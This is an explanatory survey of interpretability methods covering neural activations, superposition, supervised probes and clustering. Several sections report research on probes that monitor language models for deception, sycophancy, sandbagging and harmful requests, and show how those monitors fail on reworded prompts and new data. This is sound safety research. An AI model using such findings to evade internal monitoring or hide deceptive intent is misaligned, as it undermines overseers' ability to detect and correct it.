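# Unsupervised discovery and supervised probing of features in neural network representations

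## Hidden activations and two ways of finding features in them

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on many examples. Engineers choose the procedure, but they do not write the rules that the finished network follows, and reading the weights does not reveal those rules. Interpretability is the study of what such networks have learned. Much of it concerns the intermediate numbers a network computes between receiving an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and producing an output, such as a diagnosis or the next word.

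Researchers search a network's internal numbers for features, the properties of an input that the network represents. In supervised probing, they start with a named property, collect examples with and without it, and test whether they can tell the two sets apart using the numbers. In unsupervised discovery, they first sort the numbers into groups or break them into parts, then look for what each group or part means.

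Neither practice is new. Elman (1991) used principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main axes along which data vary, to follow the internal states of a small network as it read sentences word by word (cited in Barez, Wu and colleagues' 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Probing of language networks flourished between 2016 and 2019. By mid-2024, researchers were applying sparse autoencoders, which discover features by rebuilding each vector from a few learned directions, to models with billions of weights.

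### What an activation is

A network computes in layers. The simplest kind of layer multiplies an input vector (an ordered list of numbers) by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry, and passes each result through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output vector is the layer's activation for that input, and each position in the vector is a neuron. All the vectors that a layer could produce make up its activation space, which has as many dimensions as the layer has neurons.

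When an image classifier receives a photograph of a zebra, its early layers compute numbers that depend on edges, its deeper layers compute numbers that depend on more complex patterns, and its last layer gives a score to each possible answer, including "zebra". A researcher can record the activation at any layer.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it computes a separate activation for every token at every layer. A sentence of twenty tokens in a model with thirty layers therefore yields six hundred activations. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds to a running total that researchers call the residual stream:

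h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at one position. Because of the attention part, the activation at "bank" can differ between "the river burst its bank" and "she paid the cheque into her bank".

The simplest way to read an activation is one number at a time. Barez and colleagues describe the ideal result as a neuron that takes a large value whenever the token is "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and pushes the output towards or away from blue things when a researcher changes it. Some neurons come close to this, but many others take large values for several seemingly unrelated concepts, which researchers call polysemanticity. Single neurons are often the wrong unit in image networks too. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023)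 describes work that matched image filters (groups of neurons that detect one pattern across a picture) against labelled parts of images, and reports that weighted combinations of filters represented concepts better than single filters did.

The residual stream poses a further difficulty because its additive computation doesn't single out individual axes. One could rotate the whole space and adjust the neighbouring weights to match, and the network would produce the same outputs even though every number in the stream had changed. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to be meaningful. The axes do matter inside an MLP, because the nonlinear function acts on each number separately.

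### Concepts, features and labels

A concept is a property of inputs that a person can name, such as "contains stripes" or "written in French". A label records whether a concept applies to a particular example. A feature is a property that the network represents, whether or not anyone has a name for it.

Researchers do not use "concept" and "feature" consistently. Barez and colleagues use "concept" for units of information, including ones people have no words for, and "feature" for a geometric structure inside the network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers switch between using "feature" for a component of the model and for a property of the input. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. It helps to use "feature" only for the property, and "direction" or "region"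 for whatever carries it in activation space.

The features a network uses can differ from the concept it is trained to predict, as happens with photographs of the retina. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* reports that an Inception-v3 image classifier could determine a patient's sex from such photographs with an AUROC of 0.97. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Ophthalmologists cannot make the same judgement above chance, according to evidence cited in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. Sex is a concept, and it was the training label, but the network must infer it from something visible in the retina. Heat maps of where in the image the network was sensitive did not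 settle what that was.

People can learn to recognize a feature that had no name when a network found it. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used networks to find candidate retinal differences and then taught these to 26 ophthalmologists. The ophthalmologists did no better than chance before the training and much better afterwards (an effect size of 2.63 standard deviations). They had learned a new concept, though their improvement does not show that they now use all the information the network uses.

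### Name first or name last

Probing starts with a concept that the researcher has already named, such as "stripes". In the procedure that Lee and colleagues describe, the researcher gathers images with and without stripes, runs both sets through a trained classifier, and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains a probe, which is a small separate classifier, to distinguish the two sets of activations. The original network does not change. With a language model, the concept might be the length or tense of a sentence. Because the probe learns from labeled examples, it will not find a concept that nobody has labeled.

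Unsupervised discovery reverses the order of supervised probing by finding features first and interpreting them afterwards. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) describes the aim as finding recurring structure in activations without specifying in advance what to look for, and *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets much the same goal for networks that process images. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) took 100 million activations at a time from layers of two language models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Without using labels, they fitted statistical models that divided each layer's activation space into as many as 32,000 regions. They then had another language model read 25 passages from each of a sample of regions and judge what the passages had in common.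 Some regions covered a theme, such as films, while others covered little more than one word, such as "in".

An unsupervised method returns whatever structure fits its assumptions, so a concept that matters to the researcher may be split across many groups or form only part of a larger one. Shafran and colleagues found, for example, that emotions occupied several neighbouring regions, with no single region covering them all.

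*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) groups probing and clustering together because both relate a model's inputs to its internal states. Neither method uses the model's outputs, so a researcher who wants to know what the network does with a feature needs an additional experiment.

### Features as directions

To look for features at all, a researcher has to assume something about the shape they take in activation space. On the more common assumption, which the literature calls the linear representation hypothesis, a feature is a direction. In its strong form, every activation *h* is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions:

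h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a direction that is the same for all inputs, and each α is the strength of that feature for a given input. Projecting the activation onto φ (multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products) gives an estimate of α. Adding more of φ to the activation should strengthen the feature. In this picture, the activation for a French legal document might contain some amount of a "French" direction plus some amount of a "legal" direction, and a researcher could read or alter one while leaving the other mostly unchanged.

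If all feature directions were at right angles to each other, a space of *n* dimensions could hold only *n* of them. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, asks how a network with thousands of dimensions per layer can then represent what seem to be millions of concepts. The proposed answer is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. The number of such directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. The drawback is interference, since each feature's reading picks up a little of the others.

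Levine's illustration has five features in a plane, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. When neighbouring features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, projecting onto direction 1 gives 1.31, because direction 2 is only 72 degrees away and contributes 0.31. That error is tolerable, but if features 1 and 3 are present instead, the projections are 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are present at once, and in two dimensions hardly more than one can be. With thousands of dimensions, the directions can be much closer to right angles, so more features can be present at once.

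Superposition would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic, since each neuron's axis would overlap with many feature directions. But it remains a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues cite Lecomte and colleagues, who showed that polysemantic neurons can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons.

### Features as regions

The alternative is to treat a feature as a region of activation space where the activations of similar inputs cluster. In Rumbelow's version, every activation belongs to exactly one region. An activation can be close to both region A and region B without being a sum of the two. The French legal document would fall into one region, perhaps with other French documents or perhaps with other legal ones, depending on which similarity dominates and how finely the researcher has divided the space.

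The two pictures differ in how they handle combinations. Ten features that can each be present or absent produce 1,024 combinations. Ten directions can describe all of them, whereas a map of regions might need a separate region for each combination that occurs. Regions have an advantage where a sum of directions describes the activations poorly. Barez and colleagues take the success of simple probes, and of changing a model's behaviour by adding a single direction, as evidence that some concepts are directions. They also list a growing number of representations that are curved or spread over several dimensions, and conclude that the linear hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings rather than a universal law.

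An activation space can have both feature directions and groups of nearby activations, so finding one does not rule out the other. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of cats. If a network has directions for furriness and for pointed ears, pictures of cats will score high on these and many other directions, so their activations will lie close together and form a "cat" region. Shafran and colleagues use both regions and directions in their method, which describes each activation by the region it falls in and its displacement from that region's centre along a few local directions.

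### Four claims about a feature

Reports on this research often conflate claims that need different evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a chat model refusing harmful requests to distinguish what a study has observed from what researchers would like to conclude.

The most modest claim is that a concept is *decodable*, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations. For example, refusal is decodable at a layer if a probe can predict from that layer's activations which prompts the model will refuse. This does not show that the layer computes refusal. Joshi and colleagues note that an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. The subject of the request could be such a concept.

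Another kind of claim is that some activations form a *recognisable group*. A researcher might look through a cluster, find that nearly all its members come from requests for help with a crime, and name it accordingly. The claim is true if people who inspect the members agree on what they have in common. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cautions that a descriptive label may not capture a feature's role in the computation.

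A network *uses* a feature if altering the feature inside the network changes the output as predicted. Testing this requires an intervention, a change made to an activation while the network runs. If pushing activations in a certain direction makes the model refuse requests that it would otherwise answer, the experiment supports a claim about use under the conditions tested. According to Joshi and colleagues, it does not show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). People need not recognize a feature for the network to use it. The retinal classifier made good use of something that doctors could not see.

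The most ambitious claims are about the whole dictionary, the full set of directions or regions that a discovery method produces. One is that the dictionary is *complete*, meaning that it includes everything the network represents. Another is that it is the *network's own*, meaning that it divides the activations as the network's computation does, rather than in just one of many convenient ways. A dictionary could be complete without being the network's own, since several different sets of directions might reconstruct the same activations equally well. Joshi and colleagues make this point about sparse autoencoders, where a low reconstruction error shows that the directions describe the data, but not that they are the only ones that would. Williams and colleagues doubt that a single correct division must exist. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without supposing that one of these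 levels is the true one, and a network may likewise allow several good decompositions for different purposes. If so, "the network's own features" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what the features are supposed to explain.

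## Supervised probing: testing for a concept that has been named

Claims that a concept is decodable rest on training and testing a probe, so their reliability depends on the quality of the test. The basic method is about ten years old. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, named probes and compared them to thermometers because they can take readings at many points in a network without disturbing it. They placed a probe after each of 16 stages of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and trained it to predict the same object classes as the network. The probes' error on held-out images fell from 94% after the first stage to 31% after the last, with only one slight increase along the way.

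The improvement is possible, even though a layer cannot contain more information about a picture than its input did, because a probe measures how easily a simple classifier can use the information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to the same picture printed as hexadecimal digits. Both contain the same information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only from the photograph.

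### Training a probe

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes for deception on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their procedure is typical enough to serve as a complete example.

They first defined the concept as, roughly, the model's intent to finish a factual statement with a falsehood. To create positive and negative examples, they used each of 306 true facts twice, once after an instruction calling the assistant deceptive and once after an instruction calling it honest. In both versions the assistant's reply was the same fact, cut off five words before its end so that it could still become either a truth or a lie.

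Next they recorded activations from only the tokens of the reply, because the instruction contained the words "honest" and "deceptive" and would have revealed the label. A reply has several tokens, so they had to choose between reading the last one and averaging over all of them. They tried all 32 layers, each time training a probe on part of the training data and scoring it on the rest, and chose layer 12. Finally they fitted the probes and tested them on a held-out fifth of the facts.

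They fitted two kinds of linear probe. Logistic regression turns an activation *h* into a probability:

p(concept present | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here *w* is a vector with one weight for each number in the activation, *b* is a constant, and w·h is the projection from the previous section. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small. The boundary between "present" and "absent" is the flat surface where w·h + b = 0, and *w* is perpendicular to it, pointing toward the "present" side.

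Difference in means needs no training. It subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones:

d = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The score of a new activation *h* is *d*·*h*. With matched pairs, *d* is also the average difference within a pair, so anything the two members share cancels out.

Bajwa and Poesio reported AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, rather than accuracy. Accuracy requires a threshold above which a score counts as "present", and a threshold that suits logistic regression does not suit difference in means, whose scores are not centred on zero. Three of their five deception probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on the held-out facts.

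### How a correlated property tilts the direction

Both kinds of probe can produce a direction that differs from the concept's. The simplest case has two dimensions. A concept is +1 or −1 on the first axis, and another property, which statisticians call a nuisance, is +1 or −1 on the second. The two values match in 90% of the training examples.

Among the positive examples, the first coordinate is always 1 and the second averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the mean is (1, 0.8). The negative examples have a mean of (−1, −0.8) by the same arithmetic, so the difference in means is (2, 1.6). This direction is about 39 degrees from the concept's axis.

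When the two properties agree, a positive example sits at (1, 1) and scores 2 + 1.6 = 3.6. When they disagree, it sits at (1, −1) and scores 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. Both scores are above zero, so the probe still classifies every example correctly, but its margin is only one ninth as large when the properties disagree. If the nuisance values were only slightly larger, at 1.2 and −1.2, the difference in means would be (2, 1.92), and a positive example with the wrong nuisance value would score about −0.3 and be misclassified.

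Real activations are noisy, and with noise, the tilt reduces accuracy. Suppose each coordinate in the original example also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The tilted probe is then right about 96% of the time on data like its training data. Its accuracy falls to 81% if the nuisance stops being related to the concept, and to 62% on examples where the two always disagree. A probe pointing along the concept's axis would be right about 98% of the time in all of these cases.

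Logistic regression is less affected by the nuisance when there is no noise. If it trains for long enough without a penalty on the weights, the boundary moves to the middle of the widest gap between the classes, and *w* points along the concept's axis. With noise, the nuisance provides extra evidence about the label, so logistic regression gives it some weight too. The reliable fix is to collect examples so that the nuisance is equally common in both classes, which makes its contribution to the difference in means zero. Matched pairs do this for every property that both members of a pair share, but not for properties that the researcher accidentally changed along with the concept.

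### Curved boundaries

A linear probe can also fail on a concept that the network separates well. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, imagine an image classifier that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras. If tigers are at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1), a straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, which is all the classifier needs. But no straight line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones. Both groups have a mean of (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero.

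Crabbé and van der Schaar's remedy is to ask which examples lie nearby. They use a kernel κ, a function that gives a larger value the closer two activations are, and define the density of a concept at the point *h* as

ρ(h) = average of κ(h, positive examples) − average of κ(h, negative examples)

The region where ρ is above zero, meaning that positive examples are more densely packed than negative ones, is a natural candidate for the concept activation region. It can have a curved edge and several separate pieces, such as one around the tigers and another around the zebras. Computing ρ requires a comparison with every example, so in practice a support vector classifier replaces it, drawing a similar boundary using only some of the examples.

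They tested this on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, using 200 positive and 200 negative examples of each concept. The curved classifiers were substantially more accurate than linear ones on held-out examples, especially in the deeper layers. They also compared the share of each class that fell inside a concept's region with the share that people had labelled as having the concept. The correlation between the two across the bird classes was 0.86, against 0.52 for TCAV, an older score based on a linear probe. The comparison somewhat favours the newer method, because TCAV measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept, which need not match how often the concept is present.

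A classifier with a curved boundary does not provide a single direction along which to measure the concept or shift the network's activations. A more flexible classifier is also more able to learn distinctions that the network itself did not compute.

### The probe's own capacity

Even a linear probe can fit arbitrary labels when it has few training examples relative to the dimension of the activations. In a space of *d* dimensions, a flat boundary can produce any labelling of up to *d* + 1 points, unless the points are arranged in a special way, such as three on one line. An activation of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe trained on 400 such activations could fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones.

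Testing on held-out data exposes that sort of fitting, but it does not show that the network did anything useful. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small digit classifier before training it, and the probes' error still fell from 8% to 2% across the first random layers. Language poses a further problem because the same words occur in both the training and the test data. A probe for parts of speech might simply memorize a label for each word, such as determiner for "the" and noun for "house".

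Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how well a probe can memorize tags for words. They used the language model ELMo and a corpus whose words are labeled with 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, keeping each tag about as common as before. If "dog" was assigned the adverb tag, it had that tag in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these tags in training, so the probe could succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

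On the real task, a linear probe scored 97.2% and a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3%. On the control task, they scored 71.2% and 92.8%, so the linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 points and the larger one only 4.5. With the hidden layer reduced to 10 units, the larger probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 80.6% on the control task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the usual way to restrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity.

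Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer beat its second by 0.6 points on the real task, but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead may arise because word identity is easier to read from it.

Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorized the real task, not that it did. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control task. In that task "love" always has the same tag, although in real English it can be a noun or a verb. The best model for such a task is a pure memorizer, so the comparison favors probes that are bad at pure memorization, which the real task does not quite require.

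A control also has to rule out the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers patch them in (copy them into another run of the model). Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from an activation's position in the text alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROC is higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, a difference that position alone cannot explain.

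### Measuring effort as well as accuracy

Hewitt and Liang had to tune the size of their probes by hand to bring out the difference between the real task and the control. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that makes this tuning unnecessary. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she has to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the activations make the labels easy to predict, the message can be short.

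In the version that is easier to carry out, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels with no help from a model. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on until Bob has all the labels. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, so a coin-toss prediction costs one bit and a confident correct one almost nothing. For *K* possible labels and a first batch of *t* examples, the total is

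L = t log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next batch | probe trained on all earlier batches)

The total description length is short if the probe learns the rule from a few examples, and longer if it has to memorize each word separately, because each unseen word then adds more to the total.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a large probe of two hidden layers. On ELMo's first layer, the gap in accuracy was modest, with 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the control's random tags, but the description lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. The contrast was sharper at the layer below, where the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), yet the real tags still had the shorter description length, at 173 kilobits compared with 302.

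Description length is a good way to detect memorization, but it can't distinguish the named concept from a correlated one. If a probe can learn to predict the label from the correlated concept using only a few examples, the description length will also be short.

### The choice of examples

A probe can only learn the contrast between its positive and negative examples. Bajwa and Poesio wanted their sycophancy probe to detect replies that agree with a user's false claim, so they included many replies that agree with a true claim among the negative examples. Without these, a probe could have scored perfectly by detecting any agreement. However, they did not measure how well the probe separated the two kinds of agreement, and they acknowledge that some of its success may come from detecting repetition of the user's words.

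Sometimes the concept is already available in the network's input. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer and found that classifiers could read the doctors' five-point cancer grade from its next-to-last layer with 90% to 100% accuracy. They take this as a sign that the network rediscovered the grades, but the grade is a function of two scores in the network's input, so a layer that merely preserved those scores might give the same result. Running the same classifiers on the raw inputs would help distinguish these explanations.

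In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes meant to recognize harmful requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on test prompts from the same collections as the training prompts. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases, with no access to any network, scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. The collections evidently differed so much in wording that a probe could score well without detecting harm.

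The researchers then had a language model replace the harmful part of each prompt while keeping its form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". On one such set, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified only 20.6% of the new prompts as harmless. After rewording changed their form but not their meaning, it classified 96.0% as harmless. The probe had mostly learned the style of test prompts about harmful things. Individual words also triggered false alarms, which occurred on 40% to 80% of innocent questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

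### Predicting activations from features

When several concepts are correlated, it would help to know how much each contributes to the activations once the others are taken into account. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, do this by turning the probe around. Their encoding probe starts from a list of named features of each input and predicts the activation, using a form of linear regression. They measure the share of the variation in the activations that it fails to predict. Then they remove one set of features, fit the regression again, and see how much that share rises:

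contribution of A = unexplained share without A − unexplained share with all features

Part of the motivation for the encoding probe is that ordinary probe scores are hard to compare. In the speech model wav2vec2, a probe could identify the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The two tasks have different labels and levels of difficulty, so the higher score doesn't show that the speaker's identity is the more prominent feature. The encoding probe gave the opposite ranking, since removing the speech sounds worsened its predictions more than removing the speaker's identity did. In a version of wav2vec2 retrained to identify speakers, a probe could still decode speech sounds from the top layers, although they accounted for hardly any of the variation there.

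Shen and colleagues also tested whether probes for grammar are really detecting word identity. They gave the encoding probe both grammatical features and a numerical description of each word. Removing the grammatical features made the predictions worse for the text model BERT and for the speech models. The word descriptions contributed more than the grammatical features, but word identity as they measured it did not account for all of the grammatical features' contribution.

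These contributions depend on the list of features. If the researcher leaves out a property, its contribution may be credited to a correlated one, and a detailed set of features has an advantage over a crude one. A feature's share of the variation also does not measure its influence on the output, because a network could rely heavily on a direction along which its activations hardly vary. The encoding probe gives a better description of what the activations contain, but like other probes it cannot establish what the network uses.

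### New kinds of data

A shortcut often works only on the data where the probe learned it, so one of the most useful tests is to try the probe on examples from other sources. Many such tests on large language models appeared in 2025 and 2026, and the probes generally did poorly.

Wang and colleagues tested their probes for harmful requests on new datasets. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B that had scored 99.5% detected only 29.0% of the harmful prompts in one dataset and 41.7% in another. Several probes on other models detected almost none. Part of this drop may come from a threshold that didn't suit the new data, which would lower accuracy but not necessarily AUROC. However, the experiments with altered prompts make it unlikely that the threshold was the only cause.

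Bajwa and Poesio found that how far a probe's AUROC fell on new data depended on how different that data was from the training data. Their best deception probe scored 0.992 on a test set where, as in training, the same reply was honest or deceptive depending only on the instructions. On role-playing scenarios, where the honest and deceptive replies themselves differed, the best score was 0.706. For probes that detect high-stakes situations, the best score was 0.996 on synthetic prompts and 0.774 on real conversations. For sycophancy probes, the best score fell only from 0.976 to 0.879 when the data changed from factual claims to arithmetic in the same format.

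Bajwa and Poesio point out that an earlier probe on a 70-billion-weight Llama model scored 0.964 on the same role-playing scenarios, and they suspect that larger models represent deception more clearly. Even if they are right, probes on a large model can still fail on new kinds of lying. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to tell truth from falsehood in five areas, including facts, logic and fiction. The probes had an AUROC above 0.95 within each area and transferred well between areas, but they scored only about 0.55 on two new kinds of lying. In one, the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt had asked for a dishonest speaker, so a true statement counted as the lie because it went against what the user expected.

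A probe that works on one kind of statement can even rank another kind almost exactly backwards. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC on the negated statements was close to 0, meaning that the probes ranked the false statement above the true one in nearly every pair. Probes would behave this way if they detected whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". The problem disappeared in the middle layers. The probes had been nearly perfect on the original statements from layer 4 onwards, so the usual test could not show which of these layers was a better choice.

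Some probes work fairly well on datasets they weren't trained on. *DRIFT* (2026) describes a detector that uses the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B to find factual errors. When the detector was trained on one of four datasets and tested on the others, its AUROC was mostly between 0.72 and 0.88 using only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 using the answer as well. Training on all four datasets gave strong results on each. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, and that reliability across many conditions required both a better probe design and varied training data.

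Another approach is to restrict the directions a probe can use. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on reports about insider trading, where it scored 0.706. They then took the 100 main axes of variation in the training activations, had a language model describe each one from its most extreme examples, and kept the 19 that sounded most likely to matter in other settings. A probe confined to those 19 axes scored 0.881. On sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, the same method raised the score only from 0.606 to 0.662. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports a similar benefit from using a few directions along which activations vary as the model adopts different personas.

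### When a probe finds nothing

A low score means that one kind of probe, with a particular set of examples, did not find the concept at the layers and tokens where the researcher looked. Several of these experiments show that the concept may still be present. A linear probe for stripes could fail even when the animals formed four tidy clusters. Yoo and Skapars's first probe scored 0.606 on sandbagging, but when they trained a probe on sandbagging examples, using only the 100 axes they had taken from the role-playing data, it reached 0.869. Those axes already contained the information, but the first probe had learned the wrong direction through them.

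Poulis and colleagues found the same thing with counting. A probe trained on statements about how many of two listed cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. They looked only at the last token of each statement and note that truth might also be spread over other tokens or encoded in a way a linear probe cannot detect.

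Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all their kinds of truth and lying together, and it performed well on every one. They take this as evidence that the model has general truth directions that the narrower probes failed to find. Their result shows that poor transfer between two datasets is weak evidence against a shared direction. It is less decisive about what the model represents, because if each kind of lying had its own separate direction, the sum of those directions could also serve as one probe for all of them.

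Negative results are more convincing when the researcher has tried hard to make the probe succeed. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained over 2,000 probes on ten language models to distinguish true from false statements, then altered the statements by adding typos, rearranging the words or translating them. They retrained the probes on each altered version, so a drop in performance could not be due to a direction learned from the original statements failing to transfer. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC on one set of simple statements started at 0.96 or higher and declined as the wording became less like ordinary text. Linear and nonlinear probes declined at about the same rate, and the model's own answers about whether a statement was true got worse even faster. These results are good evidence that the distinction had become less clear inside the model, although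 a different probe might still recover some of it.

No choice of probe makes both success and failure easy to interpret. Hewitt and Liang observe that if an activation preserves all the information in the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough examples can learn any task from it. A very powerful probe would therefore succeed almost everywhere, and its success would reveal little about the network. Researchers use simple probes to make success informative, and accept that a failure may only mean the probe was too simple.

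## Clustering: grouping activations without labels

Clustering puts activations that lie close together into the same group and, unlike probing, needs no labels. If a network computes similar activations for inputs it handles in similar ways, the groups may reveal distinctions that nobody thought to label. They may also be artifacts of the method, since a clustering algorithm will divide even randomly scattered points into groups.

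### K-means

The best-known clustering method is k-means, which Stuart Lloyd devised in its standard form at Bell Labs in 1957 for encoding signals. The researcher chooses a number of clusters, *k*, and picks *k* starting centroids, often by taking *k* of the activations at random. The algorithm then repeats two steps until the clusters stop changing:

1. Assign every activation to its nearest centroid.
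2. Move every centroid to the average of the activations in its cluster.

These steps reduce the total squared distance between the activations and their centroids:

J = Σ ‖h − μ(h)‖²

The sum runs over all activations *h*, and μ(h) is the centroid of the cluster that contains *h*. Step 1 cannot increase J, because no activation moves to a more distant centroid. Step 2 cannot increase J either, because the average of a set of points is the position with the smallest total squared distance to them. There are only finitely many ways to divide a set of activations into clusters, so the algorithm eventually stops, but it may stop at a poor division.

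For example, suppose the points are the corners of a rectangle, (0,0), (0,1), (4,0) and (4,1), and *k* = 2. If the starting centroids are (0,0) and (4,0), the two points on the left form one cluster and the two on the right form the other. The centroids move to (0, 0.5) and (4, 0.5). Every point is then 0.5 units from its centroid, so J = 4 × 0.5² = 1, and another round changes nothing.

Suppose instead that the starting centroids are (0,0) and (0,1). The point (4,0) has a squared distance of 16 from (0,0) and 17 from (0,1), so it joins (0,0). Likewise, (4,1) joins (0,1). The centroids move to (2,0) and (2,1), which leaves every point two units from its centroid, so J = 4 × 4 = 16. This division is stable too, since each point has a squared distance of 4 from its own centroid and 5 from the other. K-means has grouped points that are four units apart and separated points that are one unit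 apart. The bad division gets worse as the rectangle gets wider, since its error is *w*² for a width of *w*, while the good division's error stays at 1.

The usual remedy is to run the algorithm several times and keep the result with the lowest error. Two of the six possible pairs of starting points lead to the bad division, so a random start fails a third of the time, but a set of ten random starts would fail entirely only about once in 59,000 times. A refinement called k-means++ spreads out the starting centroids by choosing each new one with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centroid already chosen. If the first centroid were (0,0), it would pick (0,1) next only one time in 34. Real activations have thousands of dimensions and may need thousands of clusters, so researchers can compare runs but have no practical way to check whether the best result is the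 best possible.

The final centroids also divide the rest of activation space into regions. A new activation belongs to the region whose centroid is nearest, and the boundary between two neighbouring regions is a flat surface halfway between their centroids.

### Agglomerative and leader clustering

Agglomerative clustering starts with every activation in a cluster of its own and repeatedly merges two clusters. Under Ward's criterion, a common rule for choosing which two, each merger is the one that adds least to the total squared error J. If clusters A and B have *a* and *b* members, merging them adds

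(ab / (a + b)) × ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

With the four points, merging the left-hand pair adds 0.5, and so does merging the right-hand pair. Merging the two pairs would then add (4/4) × 16 = 16, so the good division appears just before this much larger increase.

The method needs no random start. Its sequence of mergers forms a tree, which a researcher can cut at any level to get more or fewer clusters. However, it never undoes a merger that later turns out badly. It also stores the distances between all pairs of activations, so doubling the data roughly quadruples the memory it needs.

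Leader clustering takes much less computation. It goes through the data once, and the first activation becomes an exemplar. Each later activation joins the nearest exemplar if that exemplar is within a threshold distance, and otherwise becomes a new exemplar. The researcher chooses the threshold, and the number of clusters follows from it. With the four points, a threshold of 2 gives two clusters, 0.5 gives four and 5 gives one.

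The result can depend on which activation comes first. For example, the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line can form one or two clusters with a threshold of 1.2. If they arrive in that order, 0 becomes an exemplar, 1 joins it, and 2 becomes a second exemplar because it is too far from 0. If 1 arrives first, 0 and 2 both join it, so there is only one cluster.

### Word classes in a small network

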